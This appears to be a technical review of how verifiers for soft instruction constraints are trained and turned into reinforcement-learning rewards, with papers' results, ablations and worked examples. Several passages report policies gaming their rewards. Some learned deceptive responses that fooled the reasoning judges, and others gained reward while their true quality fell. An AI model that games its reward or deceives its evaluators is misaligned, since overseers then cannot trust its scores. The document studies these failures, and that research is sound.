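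The error rates also differ between constraints, so outputs for different constraints may not be comparable. To illustrate with invented rates, many responses avoid political topics without being told to, so d might be 0.8 for the constraint "avoid political topics", with g at 0.05. A response that certainly complies would then get 0.54. For "include a case study", d might be 0.05 and g might be 0.1, and a response that certainly complies would get 0.95. An output of 0.54 would therefore mean certain compliance with the first constraint but roughly even odds of compliance with the second.

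Even with correct labels, the classifier would tend to underestimate the chance that a borderline response complies, because its training data is half positive and half negative, while policies often satisfy about three-quarters of their constraints. Evidence that implies a 50% chance of compliance in the balanced data would imply a 75% chance when three-quarters of constraints are satisfied.

### When the errors are not random

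The derivation's most doubtful assumption is that wrongly labeled responses look like correctly labeled ones. Responses wrongly labeled positive are failed attempts to satisfy the constraint, and those wrongly labeled negative satisfy it by accident, so either kind may have features of its own. For example, a poem meant to be melancholy might mention rain and an empty chair, then end on a joke.

If the classifier can recognize such poems, its best-fitting output for them is 1, because they are all labeled 1. Its best-fitting output for accidental successes it can recognize is 0, because those are all labeled 0. The failed attempt would then rank above the success, and the result about order would no longer hold.

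Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study labeling errors whose rate varies from example to example. They show that the order can still be preserved if, roughly, errors are most common in borderline cases. But they assume that, for any input, the chances of mislabeling it if it is positive and if it is negative add up to less than 1. Recognizable failed attempts violate this assumption because the rule always mislabels them.

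A real classifier probably falls somewhere between these two cases. It starts with a good representation of what "melancholy" means, and a few thousand pairs may not be enough to override it. But it might learn to reward signs of an attempt to satisfy the constraint, such as the phrase "time constraint" in the Kathy and Sue example. Those signs would be much less useful during reinforcement learning, when every response is an attempt.

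### What the input leaves out

The input leaves out the task and any accompanying text, so the classifier never receives the story about Kathy and Sue. It can check whether the response contains something like a schedule, but not whether the argument happened on a Thursday or whether Kathy appears in the story.

For many constraints this makes little difference. A reader can usually tell whether an answer is persuasive, or suitable for high school students, without knowing the question. The omission matters when a constraint refers to something outside the response. Suppose a user attaches an article and asks for a summary that quotes its first sentence. The classifier can find a quotation but can't compare it with the article, so a plausible invented quotation should score about as well as a real one. One of the 25 suggested constraint types requires the response to follow the pattern of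 example pairs. If those pairs are in the request and not in the constraint, the classifier has nothing to compare the response with.

Other constraints use words that only the task defines. For example, GPT-4o wrote a constraint for the emotion-labeling task that requires the word "exuberant" in at least one "category description". The task lists the categories, such as joy and anger, but the classifier has to infer from the response which parts describe a category. "Keep it brief" has a similar problem, because 200 words is brief for a legal analysis but long for a text message.

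The classifier also can't detect that a melancholy poem is about a dog when the user asked for one about a cat, so another part of the reward has to check for that.

The classifier can also be given the task, as the yes/no model from Wang and colleagues and the *Soft-SVeRL* verifier are when they receive the prompt. With pseudo-labels, though, including the full instruction that the policy answered would ruin the training, because every positive example would have an instruction containing the constraint and every negative example would have one without it. The classifier could get every label right by checking the instruction for the constraint, without reading the response. During reinforcement learning the instruction always contains the constraint, so that classifier would approve every response.

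Adding only the seed request would avoid this, because both responses in a pair share it. But it would lengthen the input, especially when the classifier most needs to see the request. If a user attached a ten-page report and set five soft constraints, the classifier would have to process the report five times for every response.

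## How are verifiers that explain their verdicts trained?

A generative verifier judging the cat poem might cite the missing coats and the empty house before concluding that the tone is melancholy. Because the verdict comes last, the model can base it on what it has just written. For example, it can number a response's sentences before judging whether there are too many.

Training a verifier to explain its verdicts requires explanations as well as labels. Pseudo-labels don't come with explanations, so developers get the explanations from human experts or, more often, from a stronger model. In the second approach, called distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a larger one (the teacher).

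### Copying a larger model

Peng and colleagues trained IF-Verifier-7B because waiting for QwQ-32B's verdicts took about 80% of each training step. They made 20,000 instructions by back-translation and took the rest from two public datasets, including WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct extracted the constraints from the collected instructions and classified each as hard or soft. One of six models wrote a response to each instruction, and QwQ-32B checked the response step by step and gave a verdict. This produced about 130,000 examples.

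Peng and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already writes out its reasoning, and fine-tuned it for two epochs to predict the text of QwQ-32B's checks. The verdict is only a few words of each check, so this mostly trains the model to imitate QwQ-32B's reasoning. Like QwQ-32B in their setup, the finished verifier considers all of an instruction's soft constraints together and returns a single verdict.

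Peng and colleagues don't report how often those verdicts are correct. They tested the verifier only indirectly, by using it to train a policy. The policy scored 80.0 on IFEval when trained with IF-Verifier-7B, 77.1 with the same 7B model before distillation, and 84.5 with QwQ-32B.

They also don't mention removing QwQ-32B's mistakes from the training data, and there were probably many. On *IF-RewardBench*, QwQ-32B had an F1 of 0.865 at identifying followed constraints but only 0.455 at identifying violated ones, well below the human score. A student model that copied it perfectly would have the same weakness. QwQ-32B was also one of the six models that wrote the responses, so it judged some of its own responses.

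### Filtering the teacher's verdicts

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CRITIC*, also distilled a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, but first put its output through four filters. Their 14-billion-parameter verifier, IF-Critic, receives the instruction, the response and a checklist of constraints. It writes an explanation and a verdict for each constraint, all in one pass.

One IF-Critic example asks how college students can promote traditional culture. The answer must have three points that flow logically, each starting with "First", "Second" or "Third" and containing at most 12 words. One of the five checklist items is to answer the question, so IF-Critic can fail a response that meets the format requirements but ignores the request.

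The training data began with 55,000 instructions from real applications, chosen for quality and complexity. Two models, picked at random from a pool of 15, answered each instruction, giving 110,000 responses. To get the checklists, Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 list the constraints in each instruction, then fine-tuned a 14B model on those lists to produce new ones with less compute. They checked 1,000 of its checklists by hand and found 97.5% entirely correct.

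DeepSeek-R1 then wrote five critiques of each response. GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked whether each explanation was correct and whether the verdict followed from it. A critique was discarded if it failed either model's check, which removed 11.3% of the data.

Wen and colleagues checked length constraints separately. In the English version of the traditional-culture example, the three points have 14, 14 and 15 words, so all exceed the 12-word limit, but not by enough to be obvious. A script can count the words but may not be able to identify which part of the response the limit applies to. Wen and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct extract the relevant passages, used a script to measure their length, and gave the results to DeepSeek-R1 so that it could revise its critique.

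Wen and colleagues then used the majority verdict as the label and dropped any constraint on which less than 75% of the critiques agreed. With five critiques, at least four must agree. This filter should make the labels more accurate, but it also removes borderline cases, which the verifier will still have to judge in use.

The last filter kept the explanation whose wording was most similar, on average, to the others that supported the winning verdict. This is meant to remove explanations with unusual mistakes, since their wording should differ from the rest, but a mistake that most of the explanations share would remain.

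Wen and colleagues inspected 353 constraints from the finished data and found 96.0% of the verdicts and 92.4% of the explanations completely correct. About 14 verdicts were wrong and about 27 explanations were flawed, so at least 13 of the flawed explanations accompanied a correct verdict. Collecting the critiques cost about $4,000 in model usage fees.

### Correcting only the wrong verdicts

Wen and colleagues used 60% of this data for ordinary fine-tuning and the rest for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, making the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model.

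For each response, the fine-tuned critic wrote ten critiques. Wen and colleagues took one with at least one wrong verdict, as judged by the filtered labels, and made it the rejected output. To make the chosen output, they copied that critique and replaced only the sections with wrong verdicts. Each replacement had the correct verdict and an explanation from another of the ten critiques that had reached it. For the cat poem, a pair might look like this:

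| Constraint | Rejected critique | Chosen critique |
|---|---|---|
| Title in double angular brackets | The title is in brackets. Satisfied. | Same text |
| No commas | There are no commas. Satisfied. | Same text |
| Melancholy tone | No sad words appear. **Violated.** | The cat searches an empty house. **Satisfied.** |

Write x for the input, A for the chosen critique and B for the rejected one. With π as the model in training and π_ref as a frozen copy from the start of this stage, the DPO loss for one pair is

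L = −log σ( β log [π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] ).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. A critique's score is the increase in its log-probability since the start of the stage, multiplied by a constant β (here 0.1).

The construction helps because identical text before the changed section cancels out of the loss. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. In the example, the sections on the title and the commas are identical and come first, so they contribute the same amount to both scores, and only the section on tone affects the difference. Identical text after the changed section would cancel only approximately, because its probability depends on what precedes it. If the two critiques had been written separately, every difference in wording would affect the loss, including differences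 unrelated to the mistake.

The results support this reasoning. The full method scored 0.865, averaged over four test sets and over the F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints. Fine-tuning on all the data without DPO scored 0.819, and DPO on ordinary pairs of critiques scored lower still, at 0.805. Taking the replacement text from DeepSeek-R1 instead of the critic's own attempts gave 0.826, perhaps because the critic would rarely have written such text itself.

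If none of the ten critiques gives the correct verdict on a constraint, Wen and colleagues have no replacement text and discard the pair. This stage therefore makes the critic more reliable at judgments it already gets right some of the time, but does not train it on those it always gets wrong.

### IF-Critic's test results

People labeled 4,115 constraints in three of the test sets, and code labeled another 1,220 in Multi-IF. The table gives each judge's F1 on violated constraints, followed by its average over all the F1 scores. Each judge used the prompt that gave it the best average, so Gemini 3 Pro judged one constraint at a time and the others judged the full checklist at once.

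| Judge | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Critic | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.704 | 0.898 | 0.857 |
| o4-mini | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.579 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.570 | 0.793 | 0.801 |

IF-Critic beat its teacher on all four sets, with the largest margin on TRACE. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is much less secure, since their averages differ by only 0.009 and Gemini was better at finding violations on CFBench and Multi-IF. IF-Critic also had an advantage on EvalCritic because Wen and colleagues built that set from their own instruction data and used their own generator for its checklists. The rival judges are all at least a year old now, so a current frontier model would probably beat IF-Critic.

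IF-Critic's weaker result on Multi-IF makes sense because that set contains only constraints that code can check. Scripts corrected the counts in IF-Critic's training data, but the finished model has to count without them.

In a comparison with preference-style reward models, IF-Critic agreed with the labels on 88% to 98% of pairs when choosing the better of two responses, while the best of four other models reached 77%. Wen and colleagues excluded the pairs on which IF-Critic gave both responses the same score, which makes its advantage look larger than it is.

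IF-Critic judges the whole checklist at once, which didn't hurt its accuracy. Its average was 0.865, and it fell to 0.837 in a version trained on critiques of individual constraints. This doesn't contradict Sparrow's evidence for judging rules separately, because IF-Critic still gives each constraint its own verdict. The other items on the checklist may clarify what each one covers. Models prompted without long reasoning did worse when judging the whole list at once, with GPT-4.1's average falling from 0.794 to 0.771.

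### Learning from experts

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used human annotators, hired through the data company Surge, instead of a teacher model. The annotators marked whether each response met each criterion on a list and wrote a justification. In one example, the prompt asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, with trail names in bold, italics and underlining. The annotator notes that the response lists eight hikes, as allowed, but that its headers are only bold, and marks that criterion "No".

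He et al. (mostly at Meta) used this data to train Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than IF-Critic, as a verifier. They first fine-tuned it to reproduce the experts' written evaluations for about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts. In the second stage, the model wrote its own justifications and verdicts, and its reward was the share of verdicts that matched the experts'. For example, agreeing with the expert on six of a response's seven criteria earned 6/7, or 0.86.

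The second stage needs only the experts' yes-or-no labels, and the verifier can learn a way of reasoning that works better for it than the experts' own. But the reward doesn't depend on the justification, so a correct verdict reached for a bad reason still gets the full reward.

He and colleagues measured agreement with human labels on examples they had held out of training:

| Verifier | F1 |
|---|---|
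| Llama 4 Maverick before training | 0.515 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

Both stages helped, and the resulting verifier matched OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. These scores aren't comparable with IF-Critic's, because the test data differs and He and colleagues don't specify how they averaged F1 across satisfied and violated criteria.

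It is also unclear how much of the second gain came from reinforcement learning itself. That stage used nearly three times as many prompts, and there was no comparison run that fine-tuned on all of them. Some of the gain may also have come from fewer malformed outputs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges in two similar stages. After fine-tuning, 5% to 10% of their judges' outputs were malformed, for instance because they never stopped. Reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%, which accounted for most of its benefit. He and colleagues don't report how many of their outputs were malformed.

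Expert labels also contain errors. The *IF-RewardBench* annotators had passed a test and completed a tutorial, but their chance-corrected agreement in the first round was only 0.67. It rose to 0.87 when annotators cross-checked the labels. A verifier trained on one annotator's judgments would learn some of that annotator's mistakes and personal standards.

### What written reasoning buys and costs

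The most direct evidence on constraints comes from *IF-RewardBench*, which tested two judges with and without long reasoning. The judges assessed each constraint, and the benchmark correlated the resulting rankings of responses with human preferences. Reasoning raised the correlation from 0.284 to 0.422 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.253 to 0.285 for Qwen3-32B. Taking a majority vote over five separate judgments raised GLM-4.6's correlation further, to 0.484, but barely helped Qwen3-32B and used five times the compute.

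These judges were only prompted, and training may narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, score responses from 0 to 9 for overall quality. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores, some directly and some after reasoning. The judges that reasoned usually agreed better with gpt-oss-120b before training, but the difference was much smaller afterward.

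The reasoning and non-reasoning judges again differed greatly when used as rewards. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned rising rewards while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very highly with gpt-oss-120b, though partly by learning to write deceptive responses. The reasoning judges had to be trained to copy the teacher's reasoning, since reinforcement learning alone did not produce the same benefit. Giving the non-reasoning judges written criteria from gpt-oss-120b did not make up for the missing reasoning either.

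This is a reason not to choose a binary classifier merely because it scores nearly as well as a generative verifier on a fixed test. The evidence is not conclusive, because rating overall quality is a broader task than judging one constraint. Deciding whether a response includes a case study, for example, may require little reasoning.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a classifier worked better than generated verdicts. They trained a small linear classifier on the internal activations of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. On criteria for science answers, the classifier scored 0.835 (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria), while the same model scored 0.443 when it generated its verdicts as text. Using the classifier as the reward also produced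 a better policy than using an 8B generative judge, which took 10.7 times as long to judge.

But we can learn little about explanations from this experiment, because Xie and colleagues describe the generated output as a yes-or-no verdict, and the 8B judge wasn't trained for the task. When they fine-tuned the 1.7B model to generate verdicts, it scored 0.902 on their other dataset, compared with 0.875 for the classifier. Their results do show that a small model's activations can contain a usable judgment that doesn't appear in the text it generates.

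Judges that reason take a lot of compute to run. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to run theirs, as many as they used to train the policy, and limited the judges to 8 billion parameters to save compute. Explaining verdicts also seems to require a fairly large model. When Wen and colleagues replaced their 14B base model with the 7B version, the average score fell from 0.865 to 0.810, while the 32B version did no better than the 14B one.

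Later systems try to reduce the compute and memory these verifiers need. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains an 8B verifier on the output of a 32B model and, like IF-Critic, has it judge every criterion in one pass. Dash and colleagues use one model both to write responses and to verify checklist items, with a separate reward for each role, so there is no second model to store.

Developers can also read the explanations to find out why a response failed. Human reviewers compared explanations for 300 constraints and preferred IF-Critic's to DeepSeek-R1's slightly more often than the reverse, with many ties. However, some correct verdicts in IF-Critic's training data had flawed explanations, which is a reason not to treat an explanation as a reliable account of how the model reached its verdict.

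### Inherited errors

A student model can learn its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measures this in particle physics, using classifiers that sort jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 student-teacher pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a jet that they should have rejected, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. But distillation made the student much more accurate on jets that the teacher correctly rejected.

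Neither Peng and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report how many of their verifier's mistakes its teacher shared, but IF-Critic's results give some indication of how much filtering matters. The student averaged 0.790 without any filters, below the 0.815 of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and 0.865 with all four. A student can therefore surpass its teacher, though this one did so only after Wen and colleagues had filtered the teacher's output.

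Filtering by confidence removes most random errors but can miss systematic ones. Suppose that DeepSeek-R1 misjudges a constraint 20% of the time, at random, and that all five critiques reach the vote. At least four will be right in 73.7% of cases, at least four will be wrong in 0.7%, and the remaining quarter of cases will miss the cutoff. Fewer than 1% of the surviving labels will be wrong. But if DeepSeek-R1 misreads a constraint the same way every time, all five critiques will agree, and the wrong label will pass with full confidence. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) argues more generally that a student matching its teacher's outputs picks up the teacher's systematic errors, and that filtering by confidence reduces the problem without changing what the student imitates.

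Removing systematic errors takes information that the teacher doesn't have. This fits what happened when Wen and colleagues took out one filter at a time:

| Filter removed | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.865 |
| Checks by two other models | 0.854 |
| Choice of explanation | 0.838 |
| Majority vote | 0.829 |
| Scripts that supply counts | 0.816 |

The scripts made the most difference, and they are the only filter that doesn't rely entirely on language models' judgment. The two outside models made the least difference, perhaps because they share many of DeepSeek-R1's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found a clear case of models sharing a weakness. The outputs that misled their trained judges and gpt-oss-120b also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training.

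Scripts can correct the teacher's labels for word count but not for tone. For soft constraints like tone, the main alternative is to have people check the labels, as Xie and colleagues did for 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts. Agreement was 90.9% when criteria were weighted by importance. Most of the disagreements concerned qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and a student trained on GPT-4o's labels would learn its standards for these qualities.

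## How do separate verdicts become a training reward, and does it work?

A verifier returns one verdict per constraint, but GRPO needs a single number for each response. Ren and colleagues get that number by averaging. Code gives each hard constraint a 1 or a 0, and the classifier gives each soft constraint its probability of "satisfied". For an instruction with k constraints, the reward is

R = (r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_k) / k.

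The cat poem has its bracketed title and no commas, so it scores 1 on each of those constraints. If the classifier gives the melancholy tone 0.90, the reward is (1 + 1 + 0.90) / 3, or 0.97. If the classifier misjudged the tone and gave it 0.10, the reward would be 0.70. One wrong verdict can lower this poem's reward by at most a third of the maximum.

This is a constraint-level reward, in which partial success earns partial credit. *VISA* (2026) uses the same average, with verdicts of 0 or 1, for instructions about images. An instruction-level reward is instead 1 if the response satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. Peng and colleagues use a reward between these two, averaging a single verdict from code on all the hard constraints and a single verdict from QwQ-32B on all the soft ones.

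Suppose a response meets both of an instruction's hard constraints and two of its three soft ones. If each verdict is exactly 0 or 1, the response would earn 0.8 at the constraint level, 0.5 under the scheme from Peng and colleagues, and 0 at the instruction level.

### A group of five responses

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far a response is above or below the rest of its group:

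advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Ren and colleagues sample five responses per prompt. Suppose that an instruction has five constraints, that the responses meet 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 of them, and that every verdict is correct and either 0 or 1:

| Constraints met | Constraint-level reward | Advantage | Instruction-level reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.60 | 0 | 0 |
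| 3 | 0.6 | −0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint-level rewards have a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so training pushes the policy toward the last two responses and strongly away from the first. The instruction-level rewards are all 0, so the policy learns nothing from this group, even though some responses are clearly better than others.

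How often this happens depends on the number of constraints. If a policy meets each of five constraints 75% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of its responses meet all five. About a quarter of its groups of five responses contain no complete success. With ten constraints, only 6% of responses are complete successes, and three-quarters of the groups contain none. An instruction-level reward is therefore workable for a few constraints but becomes wasteful as the number grows.

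Averaging also discards information. The verifier may detect that a poem failed on tone, but GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so the policy needs many examples to learn which constraint it missed. Two responses can also earn the same reward by meeting different constraints. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) add in *Replay Failures as Successes* that a lower-scoring response may satisfy a constraint that a higher-scoring one misses. Training then discourages the lower-scoring response, including the part it got right.

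Using probabilities instead of 0s and 1s can turn tiny differences in the classifier's scores into large differences in advantage. Suppose that five cat poems all pass the two code checks and are all melancholy, and that the classifier gives their tone 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94. With 0/1 verdicts, every poem would earn 1 and the group would have no effect on training. With probabilities, successive rewards differ by only about 0.003, but dividing by the tiny standard deviation stretches the advantages to −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. If the small score differences track real differences in tone, this is useful extra signal. Otherwise, training pushes the policy just as strongly toward whatever else raises the classifier's score.

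### What the policies gained

Ren and colleagues trained eight policies this way, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The training set has 20,000 prompts, about a third of them math and science questions included to preserve the policy's other abilities. A correct answer to one of these questions earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. In the remaining prompts, the classifier judges about 60% of the constraints and code judges the others.

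The table shows scores before and after training for six of the policies. On IFEval, CFBench and FollowBench, a response counts as a success only if it satisfies every constraint, so these three tests are stricter than the reward. AgentIF uses long instructions from AI agent applications, with an average of 11.9 constraints each, and WritingBench grades writing on a ten-point scale.

| Policy | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench | AgentIF | WritingBench |
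|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 43.6 → 65.2 | 22.0 → 29.0 | 34.6 → 39.0 | 42.8 → 48.2 | 4.5 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 → 78.9 | 47.0 → 52.0 | 55.1 → 57.5 | 54.2 → 56.7 | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 82.4 → 85.0 | 59.0 → 63.0 | 65.1 → 66.8 | 64.9 → 66.9 | 5.5 → 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 → 83.0 | 34.0 → 40.0 | 53.8 → 57.5 | 53.4 → 55.1 | 4.7 → 4.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 → 71.7 | 36.0 → 42.0 | 41.7 → 49.1 | 47.2 → 46.9 | 5.3 → 5.6 |
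| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 → 87.1 | 66.0 → 68.0 | 60.4 → 63.8 | 57.4 → 63.5 | 7.6 → 7.1 |

Across eight policies and eight benchmarks, 62 of the 64 scores went up. Many of the gains are small, such as 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation. The two scores that fell, both shown in the table, were on AgentIF and WritingBench. The 0.3-point drop on AgentIF is negligible. The drop on WritingBench is more interesting because it happened to the policy that was best at writing, and the reward doesn't measure writing quality.

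The gains aren't comparable across policies, because some trained for 260 steps and others, including the 32B one, for only 52. The largest IFEval gain, 21.6 points, was for a weak policy trained for 260 steps.

The results also differ between versions of the work. In the first version, Ren and colleagues' policy based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83.9 on IFEval, ten points above the original model, but 52.7 on FollowBench, 2.4 points below it. The revised version reports gains on both. The earlier run probably started from a checkpoint with additional fine-tuning, so the runs are not exact repeats, but the difference is a reason to be careful with gains of two or three points. The first version also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Its average was 52.0 both before and after training, although its score on the 2025 AIME math competition fell from 38.7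 to 36.0.

In the headline result, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's IFEval score rises from 61.7 to 71.7. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks, because code judged the kind of constraint IFEval tests during training. The gains of 6.0 points on CFBench and 7.4 on FollowBench are more relevant because those benchmarks include soft constraints.

Reinforcement learning may add less when a model has already been fine-tuned on good responses. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two base models on 30,000 responses to instructions with many constraints, then trained them with GRPO. The reward was the average of 0/1 verdicts from code and a prompted judge, so responses that met only some constraints earned partial credit. GRPO raised IFEval scores by about one point for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and FollowBench scores by 4.7 and 3.6 points. On the hardest level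 of their own benchmark, few responses met every constraint even after GRPO. The share rose from 4.5% to 6.5% for Llama and to 7.0% for Qwen.

### Which parts of the reward matter

Ren and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Collie, in the last column, tests combinations of constraints on words, sentences and paragraphs.

| Training setup | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench | Collie |
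|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 25.2 |
| Full method | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 27.0 |
| No code checks | 67.5 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 20.1 |
| 0/1 verdicts instead of probabilities | 69.9 | 41.0 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| No gradual build-up of constraints | 67.7 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 25.1 |

Without code checks, the classifier's output is the only reward for following constraints. The policy still improved on three of the four benchmarks, gaining more than half as much on each as with the full method. This is the best evidence in the paper that the classifier's verdicts can train a policy. But training on the classifier alone made the policy worse at precise requirements, lowering its Collie score from 25.2 before training to 20.1.

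Replacing probabilities with 0/1 verdicts lowered scores by 0.1 to 2.0 points. Ren and colleagues attribute this to probabilities giving the policy denser feedback, which is plausible. But IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a score near 70 has a standard error of about two points, and each row in the table appears to come from a single run. Scores were higher with probabilities in every comparison, so probabilities probably help a little. The revised version of the paper omits this comparison.

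The policy trains on the incremental instructions from the labeling stage, which build up constraints gradually, so many of its prompts are easy enough to earn high rewards. Training directly on the longer instructions, without the shorter versions, lowered scores by 4.0 points on IFEval and 3.6 on FollowBench. But dropping the shorter versions also removes most of the instruction prompts, and Ren and colleagues don't explain whether they added others to compensate, so some of the loss could come from having less varied data.

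This table doesn't include a run with code checks alone, which would show how much the classifier adds. Peng and colleagues did such a run for their own system, which uses QwQ-32B to judge soft constraints. They started from Tülu 3 SFT, the version of Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training or reinforcement learning. The Multi-IF scores below are for the third turn of a conversation.

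| What provides the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, soft unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

(CFBench scores can't be compared across the two groups' tables. The untrained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 36.0 on it according to Ren and colleagues and 66.0 according to Peng and colleagues.)

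The row with soft constraints unchecked has the lowest IFEval score of any trained policy, even though IFEval tests only hard constraints, and its CFBench score is four points below the untrained model's. So checking only what code can check seems to make a policy worse at everything else. One reason is that code can check so few of the constraints in this data. Peng and colleagues put the share of soft constraints at 77.7%. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports an independent attempt to extract code-checkable constraints from about 5,000 of the same prompts. It found 1.78 per prompt, compared with an average of 6.2 constraints of all kinds.

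Leaving the hard constraints unchecked hurt performance much less. It lowered the IFEval score by 8.3 points but produced the highest CFBench score in the table, 73.0. Peng and colleagues write that removing any component makes the policy worse. The CFBench score contradicts this, though a one-point difference may be noise. Having QwQ-32B judge the hard constraints gave a better IFEval score than leaving them unchecked, even though the model has trouble counting.

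The choice of judge mattered about as much as the code. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has more than twice as many parameters as QwQ-32B but doesn't reason at length before answering, and the policy trained with it scored 7.6 points lower on IFEval. Peng and colleagues suggest it struggles because it must assess all the soft constraints in one pass. Assessing them one at a time might have narrowed the gap.

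These results support learned or prompted verdicts on soft constraints in general, but they don't show that a small classifier's verdicts are good enough. The verifier-only runs by Dash and colleagues come closer to showing this, but their 56,339 training prompts used IFEval's constraint types, so the gains don't show whether the policy would also improve on unfamiliar types.

Ren and colleagues also compared their reward with two others, using the same instructions and starting policy. In the self-rewarding method, the policy grades its own responses for general quality on a five-point scale. In ProxyReward, a strong model writes questions and answers about a topic in advance, and responses are checked against them. On IFEval, the self-rewarding method scored 65.1, ProxyReward 68.4, and the classifier combined with code checks 71.7. Without the code checks, the classifier's policy scored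 67.5 on IFEval, slightly below ProxyReward, but still led it on FollowBench, 46.7 to 45.4. The classifier's lead on IFEval may therefore depend on the code checks.

### Comparing verifiers by the policies they train

Ren and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with rewards from five different verifiers. The table lists the resulting policies with each verifier's speed and agreement with human rankings. In cells with two numbers, the first is for instructions with four constraints and the second is for instructions with five.

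| Verifier | Kendall's tau | Seconds per group | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, constraint level | 78.0 / 74.8 | 25.3 / 37.1 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, instruction level | 76.7 / 73.2 | 23.0 / 35.7 | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 58.7 / 61.2 | 5.2 / 7.4 | 69.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Bradley–Terry model, 7B | 59.3 / 48.8 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
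| Binary classifier, 7B | 62.7 / 61.2 | 0.2 / 0.3 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

Of the three 7B verifiers, the classifier produced the best policy on every benchmark. On FollowBench, the policies trained with the Bradley–Terry model and IF-Verifier-7B scored slightly below the untrained model's 41.7.

The comparison with QwQ-32B is less favorable to the classifier. When QwQ-32B judged each constraint separately, as the classifier does, it trained a better policy on all three benchmarks, by 0.8 points on IFEval, 4.0 on CFBench and 2.0 on FollowBench. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues write that QwQ-32B agrees better with people than their classifier does but trains a worse policy. They are describing QwQ-32B with an instruction-level reward, and even then the claim holds only for IFEval and FollowBench.

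Part of the classifier's reported advantage therefore comes from rewarding each constraint separately. Switching the same model, QwQ-32B, from instruction-level to constraint-level rewards raised the scores of the policy trained on them by 2.6, 1.0 and 5.3 points. Ren and colleagues say that their instruction-level setup follows Peng and colleagues. But Peng and colleagues give half credit to a response that meets all the constraints of one kind and not the other, so the setup in this table may be harsher than their method.

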